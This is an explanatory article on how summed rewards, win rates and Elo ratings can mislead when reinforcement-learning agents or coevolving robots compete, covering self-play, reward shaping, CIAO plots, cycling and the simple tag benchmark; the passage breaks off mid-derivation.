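# Misleading Aggregate Rewards in Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

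## Why a combined reward says little when agents compete

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives. It is used for board games, video games, warehouse robots, driving and electronic markets, and in many of these applications the programs compete. People training such a system often track a single measure, which may be the sum or average of all agents' rewards, a team's score, or the rate at which one side beats the other. When a program learns alone, a rising reward means that it is doing better on its task. When programs compete, the measure is much harder to interpret, because each side's score depends on the other side's skill and both are changing. It can stay flat whether both sides are getting far better or forgetting how to play.

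### Agents, returns and games

An agent observes its environment, acts on it and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end state or a time limit. The return is everything the agent earns in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_i=\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$$

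Here $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Many papers call it a Markov game and credit Michael Littman's 1994 paper, which the blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* tries to correct. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines the game by its agents, its states, the actions open to each agent, a reward function for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given all agents' actions, and a distribution over starting states. At every step all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent gets its own reward.

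The relationship between the agents' reward functions determines the type of game. In a zero-sum game, the rewards of all agents add up to zero at every step. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward, so they have no reason to compete. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards, and in most such games the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, two drivers at a junction each want to go first, but both want to avoid a crash.

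Except when all agents share a common reward, "each agent maximises its return" doesn't fully specify a goal. The same blog post explains that an agent's return usually depends on the other agents' policies, so nobody can decide whether a policy achieves its goal without knowing those policies. The usual solution is to define the goal over all policies at once, for example as a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. If a policy has no fixed quality apart from its opponents, a curve of its returns against a changing opponent doesn't measure its quality.

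Self-play and reward shaping are both common in adversarial training. Self-play means training an agent against itself, its past versions or an opponent that learns at the same time. Reward shaping means giving extra reward for intermediate steps to make the main goal easier to learn. For example, the documentation of Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents inside a game engine, gives a typical bonus of +0.1 for forward velocity when the task is to walk. When Cohen (2020) announced self-play for the toolkit in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents*, he noted that its tennis and soccer environments had previously needed "significant reward engineering" before agents trained reliably. Both methods can make aggregate rewards misleading, as the arithmetic shows.

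### Four aggregates and what each leaves out

Start with the sum over all agents. In a zero-sum game with a common discount factor it is always zero, and the proof takes one line:

$$\sum_i G_i=\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t r_i^t=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i r_i^t=\sum_t\gamma^t\cdot 0=0$$

In a zero-sum game, a plot of the combined reward gives no information about the policies. The sum is zero whether the players are two masters, two agents that move at random, or a master and a beginner. Almost the only use of the plot is to check the code, because if the sum changes, the game as implemented isn't zero-sum.

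Quite often it does move, because somebody has added shaping. Write each agent's reward as a contest part $z_i$, which cancels across agents, and a shaping part $s_i$, which doesn't:

$$r_i=z_i+s_i,\qquad \sum_i z_i=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i r_i=\sum_i s_i$$

When the two agents' rewards are added, the rewards for winning and losing cancel and only the bonuses remain. Suppose two tennis agents each get +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing it, and 0.01 each time they touch the ball. Early in training, a point lasts 4 touches and the undiscounted sum is 0.04; later, it lasts 40 touches and the sum is 0.40. The same increase could come from agents that have learned to return hard shots or from agents that stall by patting the ball back and forth without trying to win.

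In a mixed game without reward shaping, the sum is more informative because some outcomes are better for every agent. But it still doesn't show which agents gained. If one agent's return rises by 10 and another's falls by 8, the total rises by 2, just as it would if each had gained 1.

The mean over agents is the sum divided by the number of agents, so it is also zero in every zero-sum game. It looks more like a single agent's learning curve than the sum does, which probably makes it easier to misread. In a mixed game with sides of unequal size, the mean weights each side by its number of agents, so a change in the larger side's reward can outweigh a change in the smaller side's.

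A shared team reward doesn't cancel out, because it belongs to only one side. It works well when there is no opponent. Albrecht and colleagues consider the common reward sufficient for informative learning curves in common-reward games, much like those for a single agent. Against a learning opponent, the same curve becomes ambiguous, because a team's reward rises both when the team improves and when the opponent gets worse. The shared reward also doesn't show which team members contributed to it, so an agent may receive a reward that only its three teammates earned.

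The win rate between agents trained together depends on both agents. When A's rate goes from 50% to 70%, A may have improved or B may have got worse. When an agent plays a copy of itself in a game with equal starting positions, its expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is 50% by symmetry, whatever its policy. Shaping bonuses cannot inflate a win rate, which is an advantage over a reward, and people tend to trust it more because it measures what they care about.

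### Three histories behind one win rate

Suppose we save copies of two agents, A and B, at the start ("old") and end ("new") of a stretch of training. Old A wins 50% of its games against old B, and new A also wins 50% against new B. The training log contains only these two numbers because old and new versions never played each other. The tables fill in the missing matches for three hypothetical training histories. Every entry is A's win rate.

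Both agents improved:

| | old B | new B |
|---|---|---|
| old A | 50% | 20% |
| new A | 80% | 50% |

Both agents stagnated:

| | old B | new B |
|---|---|---|
| old A | 50% | 50% |
| new A | 50% | 50% |

Both agents got worse:

| | old B | new B |
|---|---|---|
| old A | 50% | 80% |
| new A | 20% | 50% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is identical in all three tables, and the diagonal is what a self-play chart plots. To see what it leaves out, let $w(a,b)$ be A's win rate when version $a$ of A plays version $b$ of B. Adding and subtracting $w(\text{new},\text{old})$ splits the change in A's score into two parts:

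$$\underbrace{w(\text{new},\text{new})-w(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{what the chart plots}}=\underbrace{w(\text{new},\text{old})-w(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{A's gain against the old opponent}}+\underbrace{w(\text{new},\text{new})-w(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{effect of the opponent's change}}$$

In percentage points, the three histories are

$$0=(+30)+(-30),\qquad 0=0+0,\qquad 0=(-30)+(+30)$$

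To know whether A learned anything, a reader needs the first term on the right, but the chart shows only the total, in which the first and second terms have cancelled.

The missing match takes little compute. It needs a frozen opponent, meaning a saved copy of B that no longer learns, and a modest number of games. If the true win rate is 50%, a hundred games give a standard error of five percentage points ($\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5/100}=0.05$), which is enough to distinguish 80% from 50% but not 53% from 50%.

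Whether an agent has improved can depend on which opponent it is measured against. The split above measures A's gain against old B, but it could also be measured against new B, as $w(\text{new},\text{new})-w(\text{old},\text{new})$. The two calculations agree in the three tables, but they can differ. Suppose old A and old B are evenly matched, as are new A and new B, but new A beats old B 80% of the time and old A beats new B 80% of the time. Then A's change is worth +30 percentage points against old B and −30 against new B, so no single number describes A's progress. The problem is worse in games where strategies beat each other in a circle. If two rock-paper-scissors players both move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, they seem to improve at every step but end where they began, which is an example of cycling. Testing against one frozen opponent is therefore much better than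 testing against none, but a single result is evidence about that opponent and, more weakly, about others like it.

Albrecht and colleagues show this problem in a real training run. They plot the learning curves of two agents in a zero-sum game, each trained with a standard algorithm (independent advantage actor-critic, or A2C) for a million environment steps, next to the curve of a single agent learning alone. The single agent's curve is easy to interpret, but the other two show no visible progress, even though either agent could by then beat an untrained one. Neither pulled ahead because both had improved together.

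The textbook recommends two remedies and describes the weaknesses of each. One is to evaluate the learners at intervals against a static opponent, either a pretrained agent or a hand-written program. A decent hand-written opponent may be difficult to build for hard games, and its skill must not be too far from the learners' own. A chess program far above their level beats them every time, so the evaluation shows no improvement until they come near that level.

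The other remedy is to keep earlier versions of the agents and check that newer ones usually beat them. AlphaStar, the program that reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, did this as part of its training. It froze a copy of each main agent every two billion training steps and added it to a pool. The main agents spent 35% of their training playing against themselves and the rest against past policies from the pool. AlphaStar chose many of those opponents by the learner's estimated chance of beating them, so it already had to estimate the off-diagonal entries, the win rates between current and past versions. Such a pool helps within one project, but as Albrecht and colleagues point out, it is harder to use for comparing two algorithms unless both face the same pool.

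### What RLlib and ML-Agents record

The problem matters more in practice because RLlib, a widely used reinforcement learning library, records per-agent rewards but uses their sum as its headline number. The reference pages of Ray, the open-source project that includes RLlib, define the return of a multi-agent episode as "the sum of all single-agents' returns". According to Ray's source code, RLlib adds up the agents' returns when an episode ends, averages the totals over a window of recent episodes and logs the result as the mean episode return, along with a minimum and a maximum. An earlier Ray reference page also lists a `total_reward` summed across all agents, with the breakdown by agent in a separate field. In the example training loop of Ray's *MetricsLogger API*, a guide to RLlib's logging, the reward figure on each printed line is `episode_return_mean`. This figure is sensible in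 the example, which has only one agent, but the same code prints zero in a two-player zero-sum game.

The code also logs a return for each agent and for each module, which is a network that one or more agents use. The per-agent return is the one to plot. The per-module return can mislead because RLlib adds together the returns of all agents that share a module. In self-play, both players commonly use the same network, so their module's return is again the sum over all agents, which is zero in a zero-sum game.

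This problem lies in the reporting and doesn't affect the training itself, but the two are easy to confuse. In the RLlib forum thread *Any other metric other than "episode_reward_mean"*, amohazab described a simulated auction and asked how to make each bidder pursue its own reward, believing that RLlib maximises the aggregate, which the thread calls by its older name. Another user replied that the aggregate is only a summary statistic and that RLlib optimises each agent on its own returns. amohazab was still puzzled that the total kept rising, since the highest total is the best outcome for the group and may be far from a Nash equilibrium. In a mixed game, agents that each pursue their own reward can raise the total for a while even though nothing steers them towards its maximum. However, a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest mean episode return, or lets a tuning program rank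 settings by it, is selecting on the sum. In a shaped zero-sum game, that amounts to selecting the agents that collect the most bonuses.

PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent environments, includes a utility function that plays random actions and reports the average total reward. Its developers warn in the code that summing rewards across agents makes the function "unsuited for use in zero-sum games".

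Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a page about self-play, correctly warns that in adversarial games cumulative reward "may not be a meaningful metric by which to track learning progress", because it depends entirely on the opponent's skill. Unity's *Using TensorBoard to Observe Training*, however, says that Cumulative Reward, the mean episode reward over all agents, should increase during a successful training session. A newcomer to self-play who has read only the TensorBoard page may conclude that a flat line means failure.

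The forum thread *MeanReward for Self-Play POCA Learner* seems to describe a similar case. A user was training teams in a game modelled on Unity's two-against-two soccer example, and after ten million iterations the mean reward was still exactly zero while the skill rating kept falling. The zero is more likely to have come from how ML-Agents records rewards than from the game being zero-sum. The user rewarded goals with a group reward, +1 to the team that scored and −1 to the other. Unity's *Learning Environment Design Agents* explains that ML-Agents treats group rewards differently from individual ones, so rewarding a group is not equivalent to rewarding each of its members. Unity's source code also prints "Mean Reward" and "Mean Group Reward" separately to the console. If no agent ever received an individual reward, the mean reward would be zero however the teams played. The user reported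 a mean group reward a small fraction below 0.1, which is about what one would expect from two teams that win almost equally often. The falling rating was the only real sign of trouble, and neither mean could explain it.

A second user in the thread reported a clearer pattern in a two-against-two card game. The rating rose and the mean group reward was positive until step 200,000, when the toolkit switched to training the other team. After that, the rating dropped rapidly and the group reward was negative. This is at least consistent with the reward curve having tracked one team's advantage over the other, which had little to do with how well either team played.

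### Elo ratings

The skill rating in question is an Elo rating, a system named after Arpad Elo and best known from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a match. In the standard formula, player A's expected score against player B is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A player rated 2100 should score 85% against one rated 1800, an example that Unity's page also uses. After the match each rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

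$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the rating change. In Unity's tennis example, both players start at 1200 and $K$ is 16. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so if A wins, A's rating rises to 1208 and B's falls to 1192. A player earns more points for beating a much stronger opponent and hardly any for beating a much weaker one.

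Unlike a raw reward, the rating takes the opponent's strength into account. In the first of the three histories, new A beats old B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points; in the third, new A would be about 240 points behind. The rating can reflect this difference only if old and new versions play each other. If new A plays only new B, with equal ratings and equal results, the expected change per match is $K(0.5-0.5)=0$, and the Elo curve is as flat as the win rate it comes from. ML-Agents avoids this by saving a copy of the policy at regular intervals and using the copies as opponents. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course*, which teaches self-play with the toolkit, notes that longer intervals between copies give opponents a wider range of skill. Averaging both players' ratings would bring back the old problem, because one player gains what the other loses. In the tennis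 example, the average is 1200 before and after the match.

The Elo rating also depends on the reward. Unity's older guide *Training Self Play* says that the Elo calculation treats an episode's final reward as its result, and that this reward must be exactly +1, 0 or −1. A shaping bonus on the last step can therefore corrupt the rating as well as the reward. The guide advises using shaping more conservatively than usual in adversarial games.

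An Elo rating is meaningful only within the group of players that produced it. The starting value of 1200 is arbitrary, so two training runs that both end at 1600 may differ widely in strength if their agents have never played each other. Giving each player a single rating also assumes that players can be ranked in order of skill. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of ratings predicts all three results. Even a long, steady rise in Elo reflects only matches against opponents in the pool, so it puts no upper bound on exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained specifically to beat the policy could gain.

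## Predator and prey robots that evolve against each other

Researchers in evolutionary robotics were already concerned about the missing matches between old and new opponents in the 1990s, well before deep reinforcement learning. They used evolution instead of gradient-based learning to train their robots. In this method, a program keeps a population of candidate controllers, usually the connection weights of small neural networks, and scores each candidate in a series of trials. It copies the best ones with random mutations, discards the rest and repeats the process. The score, called fitness, plays the same role as the return in reinforcement learning.

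In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve together and supply each other's opponents. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) treat this and self-play as two names for one method. Evolution and gradient learning change a controller in different ways, but both have the same measurement problem, because an individual's fitness depends on which opponents it faces.

Researchers hoped that coevolution would produce an arms race. As predators get better, only better prey survive, and these in turn favour still better predators, so the task gets harder at roughly the pace the robots improve. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who described arms races in nature in 1979, also listed how they can end. One side may die out, one side may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own, both may get stuck at a local optimum, or the race may run in circles forever. As *MatrixWorld*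 (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) points out, Dawkins and Krebs also remarked that the predators' capture rate need not rise during an arms race, since the prey are improving too.

### Robots, arenas and scores

In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller simulated pursuers and evaders whose sensors and controllers both evolved. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, and evaders evolved eyes pointing sideways or backwards, like gazelles. Cliff and Miller reported that both sides were adapted rather specifically to their opponents' current tactics. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) concluded that the simulations had probably not produced progress towards more general strategies, even though the eye positions look like the result of a successful arms race.

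Nolfi and Floreano used small wheeled Khepera robots in a walled arena 47 cm square. The predator had a camera with a 36° field of view. The prey could drive twice as fast but had only infrared sensors, which detect objects within 3 or 4 cm. Each population had 100 individuals and evolved for 100 generations. Every individual competed against ten opponents, the best from each of the previous ten generations. The 20 highest scorers each produced five mutated offspring. The published results come from simulation, but the researchers had also run the basic experiment on real robots and found no significant difference in performance.

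A trial ended when the predator touched the prey, or after 50 seconds. If the predator made the catch, it scored 1 and the prey 0; if the prey escaped, the scores were reversed. The mean of the two scores is therefore always 0.5, so a combined fitness curve, like the summed reward of a zero-sum game, can't show whether either side is improving. Logging the two sides separately is better, but still isn't enough to show this.

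### The Red Queen effect

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country one has to run as fast as one can just to stay in the same place. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen used this image to describe species that must keep adapting because their competitors do. In coevolution, the Red Queen effect means that both sides keep changing while their scores against each other stay the same. A flat fitness curve, like a flat win rate between A and B, can therefore mean either mutual progress or stagnation.

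In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predators and prey for 150,000 generations in an arena three metres square, with trials of up to 100 seconds. A prey's fitness was the fraction of the trial that it survived, and a predator's was 1 minus that fraction. (The paper's appendix swaps the two definitions, apparently by mistake.) The average fitness of the prey rose and that of the predators fell, then both stayed fairly stable. Anyone who saw only these curves would conclude that the predators had got worse.

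The predators had improved. Prey from generation 150,000 scored about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000 but only about 0.75 against predators from their own generation, so the old predators scored about 0.1 against these prey and the new ones about 0.25. The prey had improved too, since the late predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only 0.25 against prey from their own generation. These results fill in three cells of the 2×2 table of old and new predators and prey, and they show that the predators' curve fell because the prey had improved more.

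### CIAO plots and master tournaments

Cliff and Miller proposed a way to see such changes in 1995. They called it the CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". For the predators, it works like this:

1. During the run, save the best predator and the best prey of every generation.
2. After the run, let each saved predator play the saved prey of its own generation and of all earlier ones.
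3. Enter the results in a grid with one row per predator generation and one column per prey generation.
4. Colour each cell by its result and look for a pattern.

Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament extends each row to the prey of later generations and then averages it, so that every predator gets one score against the best prey of the whole run. The same goes for the prey. Here is a small invented example of an arms race, in which each entry is the percentage of trials that the predator wins:

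| | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Predator 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Predator 3 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Predator 4 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

During the run, the researcher sees only the diagonal, where the predators win 50% in every generation. The predators' CIAO plot covers the diagonal and everything below it. The master tournament averages each whole row, which gives the four predators 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%. Averaging each column and subtracting each average from 100% gives the prey the same four scores, so both sides have improved steadily.

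Comparisons within a column of the grid show whether predators improved, because the prey is fixed and only the predator changes. Within a row, only the prey changes, so Predator 4 winning 80% against Prey 1 and 50% against Prey 4 is evidence that the *prey* got better. A single row of a CIAO plot can therefore look like predator progress even when the predators did not improve and the prey did.

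The grid also helps separate the three kinds of progress that Simione and Nolfi distinguish. Local progress means doing better against current opponents. Historical progress means also doing better against earlier opponents, and global progress means doing better against all possible opponents, including those the agent has never met. No finite grid contains all possible opponents, so researchers approximate them with opponents from later generations or, more convincingly, from a separate run.

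When Nolfi and Floreano held a master tournament for their basic experiment, average performance over ten runs did not rise. In the best single run, both sides improved for a while and then their performance dropped suddenly, as effective strategies that had evolved were lost. Predators from later generations were not noticeably better at catching early prey than early predators were at catching late prey.

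### Cycling, and why ratings miss it

Simione and Nolfi explain how this can happen with four strategies. Population 1 uses strategy A, which beats strategy B of population 2. A small mutation turns B into C, which beats A, so population 2 switches to C. Population 1 then switches from A to the similar strategy D, which beats C. But B beats D, so population 2 goes back to B, and population 1 goes back to A. Each switch improves a population's performance against its current opponent, but after four switches both populations are back where they started.

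Nolfi and Floreano had watched their robots go round such a loop. The predators alternated between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come close, and the prey alternated between keeping still near a wall and driving fast around the arena. Chasing works against prey that keep still. Fast prey escape a chaser but blunder into a predator that waits, and a waiting predator never catches prey that keep still. In the best run, the prey began driving fast at generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. Real behaviour was messier than the diagram, since each strategy was a class of similar ones and won only with some probability. If we assume that the better strategy wins 80% of trials, one lap of the loop gives this grid:

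| | Prey 1 (still) | Prey 2 (fast) | Prey 3 (fast) | Prey 4 (still) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 (chases) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Predator 2 (chases) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Predator 3 (waits) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Predator 4 (waits) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The diagonal now swings between 80% and 20%, and each upswing would look like learning on a training chart. Every row averages 50%, so the master tournament is flat. In the arms race above, the diagonal was flat and the row averages rose.

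Elo ratings can't predict results that run in a circle, so they fail on this loop too, because A would need a higher rating than B, B than D, D than C, and C than A. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors players each favour a different move and all meet equally often. Each wins half of its games, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pairing, although no pairing is even.

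The rating can also rise without limit. Suppose each new version of an agent plays only the version before it and wins 80% of the games, which puts it about 240 points ahead. After moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, the agent has gained about 720 points but is the same agent it was at the start. Adding older versions to the pool stops the climb, but the ratings still have nothing meaningful to converge to.

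Cycling can result from limits in the robots' sensors rather than a fault in the algorithm. Some of Nolfi and Floreano's prey found a combined strategy, circling until they detected a predator and then fleeing at speed. In principle, this strategy could have beaten both kinds of predator, but the prey had no sensors on the left and right of their rear and often noticed an attack too late. When the researchers gave the prey a camera with a 240° view, both sides improved in the master tournament for many generations, even though the selection method stayed the same. Nolfi and Floreano argue that where no general strategy exists, or evolution is unlikely to find one, switching to whatever beats the current opponent is the best a population can do. That seems right, but it makes the fitness curve even less useful, because its swings look the same whether or not evolution could have found a better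 strategy.

### Disengagement and mediocre stable states

Populations can only cycle while each still challenges the other. Disengagement occurs when one side becomes so dominant that the other no longer gets a signal to learn from. If all 100 predators in a population catch nothing, they all score 0, and selecting the best 20 is random. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack (2001) studied failures of coevolution in a deliberately minimal setting, and John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock (2004) proposed countering disengagement by making the dominant side less virulent.

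Papers use different terms for disengagement. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, call it "detachment" and name two common triggers, a fitness landscape that has gone flat for the weaker side and populations that evolve at different speeds. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, uses "Red Queen effect" for the loss of signal, although most of the literature uses that term for mutual adaptation. On a chart, disengagement appears as one flat line near the maximum and another near the minimum. Their average is 0.5, as it is throughout the run. Simione and Nolfi guarded against disengagement by making the prey robots slightly faster, so that neither population's average fitness would reach either extreme.

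Nolfi and Floreano produced the same loss of signal with a frozen opponent. To test whether coevolution could solve problems that ordinary evolution couldn't, they took the best prey from a coevolved run, stopped it from evolving, and evolved new predators against it from scratch. The test used a larger arena with 13 obstacles and robots that located each other by lamps and light sensors. In eight of ten attempts, the best new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. The first generations almost never made a catch, so nearly all of them scored zero and selection had no basis for choosing among them. Predators that had coevolved with such prey had met easier ones first, and in nine of ten runs the best of them caught the best prey at least 25% of the time.

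In the same test on all the earlier set-ups, however, ordinary evolution starting from scratch soon bred predators and prey that beat the frozen champions at close to the best possible rate. These included champions from the runs with cameras, where the master tournament had shown clear progress. Breeding a specialist against one fixed policy roughly measures how exploitable that policy is, and by that measure the champions were weak. A rising master tournament score shows that an agent beats more of the opponents in the grid, but it doesn't measure how easily a new opponent could defeat that agent.

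Two populations can also hold each other in balance although neither is good at the task, a situation Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called "mediocre stable states". Casas describes a related problem, "mediocre objective stasis", in which populations keep cycling without objective improvement. In both cases, scores within the run can look good, so an outside measure is needed. In their 2001 work on evolving poker players, which Casas reviews, Jason Noble and Richard Watson added unchanging, hand-written strategies to the set of opponents. These strategies were far from optimal, but they gave the population a fixed point of reference.

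Sometimes only one side improves. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) tested each side separately against random behaviour and found that predators became more successful, while the prey's ability to evade them was not significantly better than random. The researchers therefore declined to claim coevolution. They suspect the cause was the reproduction rule, under which a prey reproduced if it was near a predator when that predator died. A prey might be close because it was skilled at staying near without being caught or because it couldn't get away, so selection for evasion was weak.

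### Keeping past opponents in a hall of fame

An obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents and continue testing against them. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced this method in the 1990s. They called the archive a hall of fame because it holds the best individual from every generation. Deep self-play uses the same idea when it mixes past opponents into training.

Nolfi and Floreano tried a version of the archive method in which each robot competed against ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations. It worked in the basic set-up, where master tournament scores rose towards the maximum and the robots refined their strategies instead of switching between them as they had before. In direct matches, robots evolved with the archive also tended to beat robots evolved without it, though by a smaller margin than expected from the two master tournaments.

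When the prey had cameras, the two tests disagreed. Scores in the master tournament again rose more steeply with the archive, but the robots bred without it tended to win direct matches, with a lot of variation between runs. The master tournament was misleading because it grades each run against its own opponents, and it is easier to do well against a narrow set of opponents. Only cross-play between the two methods exposed this bias. Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that as an archive grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of the tests, so there is less pressure to deal with them.

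Simione and Nolfi conclude from this that an archive guarantees historical progress but not global progress, because agents overfit to the opponents in it. The camera experiment fits the claim about global progress well, but "guarantees" is too strong for historical progress. Even the best run with the archive in the basic set-up had two phases in which the prey lost to most predators from only a few generations before.

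Simione and Nolfi also discuss the opposite approach of generating new random opponents for every test. This avoids overfitting to an archive, but random opponents never get stronger, so agents don't learn to beat strong ones.

### Holding opponents back for validation

Their own algorithm borrows from supervised learning, where developers keep part of the data out of training to check that a model hasn't merely memorised the rest. Each population has 80 individuals. The algorithm runs in phases of 100 generations, which work as follows when the predators are evolving:

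1. Sort the 80 prey into ten groups according to which predators do well against them, and take the fittest prey from each group.
2. For each of these ten prey, choose the predator that does best against it.
3. Evolve the ten predators against the ten prey. In each generation every predator produces one mutated copy, which replaces it if it scores at least as well.
4. Test the ten evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey, and keep the best 80.

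The last step removes opportunists, meaning predators that improved against the ten training prey but got worse against the other 70. Strong opponents count for more in the ranking. Every 500 generations, the two sides swap roles.

For comparison, Simione and Nolfi ran two control algorithms. The simplified one keeps the validation step but picks the ten opponents with the highest average fitness and ranks by plain averages. The plain one evolves all 80 individuals against all 80 opponents, with nobody held back. There were five runs of each. The table gives the last generation at which they still found statistically significant progress:

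| Algorithm | Historical progress | Global progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full | predators 130,000; prey 140,000 | predators 80,000; prey 120,000 |
| Simplified | predators 140,000; prey 140,000 | predators 90,000; prey 110,000 |
| Plain | none | none |

The global figures are the better evidence because they come from the column comparison, which isolates an agent's own improvement. Simione and Nolfi compared earlier and later agents against the same opponents, those of generation 150,000. For the historical figures, they compared one agent's results against old and current opponents, so the entry for predators is, strictly speaking, evidence that the prey improved.

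The plain algorithm runs 6,400 matches per generation (80 against 80), while the full algorithm runs 100 (10 against 10) plus a larger round of tests at the end of each phase, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the plain algorithm's failure. The simplified algorithm, which differs from the full one only in how it picks and ranks, still made long-term progress, so the validation step probably accounts for most of the difference from the plain one. Cross-play results also support this, since predators and prey from the full algorithm scored significantly higher against opponents evolved by either control than against opponents evolved by their own method.

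Simione and Nolfi also measured the complexity of behaviour, independently of winning, as the average change in a robot's driving and turning speeds from one step to the next. With the full algorithm, this measure rose until generation 90,000 and correlated strongly with performance against the final opponents (0.90 for predators, 0.95 for prey). With the plain algorithm, it didn't change significantly, and the correlations were close to zero.

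Five runs per algorithm is a small sample, and the opponents of generation 150,000 came from the same experiment as the agents they tested. The researchers acknowledge that passing a test against a limited set of validation opponents doesn't guarantee global progress. Still, the pattern was the same when they added an obstacle to the arena. Agents made lasting progress under both algorithms that hold opponents back, but made none under the plain algorithm after the first 10,000 generations.

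### An attacker, four defenders and a misleading survival time

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained four defenders, who share one policy, against an attacker that designs enemy units and sends them down a board with ten lanes. The defenders try to survive as long as possible, and the attacker tries to end the game quickly. Both sides learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm, in Unity's ML-Agents. To test what happens when one side doesn't adapt, Hill then trained each side separately against an opponent that acted at random and never learned. All training lasted 500 episodes, and the figures are averages over 100 runs.

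| | Both sides learn | Only defenders learn | Only attacker learns | Both sides random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average episode (steps) | 83 | 216 | 14 | 19 |
| Episodes in which defenders spread out | 92.6% | 13.2% | – | 0.8% |
| Episodes in which defenders focus on one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% | – | 0.5% |
| Episodes with attacks on both flanks | 94.0% | – | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Episodes with units sent in tandem | 98.2% | – | 21.2% | 6.7% |

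The defenders that trained against the random attacker survived far longer than the others, lasting 216 steps compared with 83. But they seldom coordinated. Per step, they spread out or focused about as rarely as defenders that acted at random, while defenders that faced a learning attacker did so roughly 50 to 70 times as often. They survived longer mostly because their opponent was weak. Similarly, the attacker that trained alone ended games fastest but used few tactics, although it used tandem attacks about five times as often per step as a random attacker.

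Hill concludes that mutual adaptation drives the development of strategy. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that agents learn few tactics from an opponent that plays at random. It didn't include a frozen copy of a trained opponent, from which agents might have learned much more before surpassing it. Hill also argues that alternating strategies keeps agents from forgetting old skills, but Nolfi and Floreano saw populations lose skills in such cycles and have to rediscover them. Hill's chart of survival time rising in waves can't be used to settle the disagreement, because it illustrates the typical pattern rather than plotting data from a run. Matches between early and late versions of the agents could settle it, as could a match between the defenders that survived 216 steps and the attacker that had learned to beat better-coordinated defenders, but Hill reports neither.

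## The simple tag benchmark: three predators and one faster prey

In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, the predator's and the prey's scores always added up to 1. In simple tag, a chase game that researchers have used to test deep reinforcement learning since 2017, the total reward rises with every touch, which makes it look like a learning curve. But a touch adds the same amount whether the predators have improved or the prey has got worse, and the total also includes a penalty for leaving the arena that can cancel out the reward from touches.

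### The rules of the chase

Simple tag is one of several small two-dimensional worlds in which discs move and collide. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used these worlds to test MADDPG, a learning algorithm that has since become a common baseline. The game is now part of the PettingZoo collection, and the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* contains the exact rules.

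Three predators chase one prey around two round obstacles for 25 steps. The prey has a top speed of 1.3 against the predators' 1.0, and it accelerates faster (4 against 3). A lone predator chasing from behind can't catch it, so the predators have to work together to cut off its escape. Every agent sees where all the others are. At each step, an agent can do nothing or push itself left, right, up or down.

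A contact occurs when the centres of a predator and the prey are less than 0.125 apart. Contact doesn't end the episode or stop the prey. If the two discs still overlap at the next step, the game counts another contact, so five contacts can be five separate catches or one collision that lasts five steps.

The documentation gives the predators' reward as "+10 for each collision", which sounds like a payment to the predator that made the touch. The code is more generous. Each predator's reward function goes through all three predators and adds 10 for every one that is touching the prey, so a touch by one predator pays all three. The prey loses 10 for each predator touching it. One contact therefore changes the total by

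$$3\times 10-10=+20$$

Let $C$ be the number of contacts in an episode and $B$ the sum of the prey's penalties for leaving the arena. Then, without discounting,

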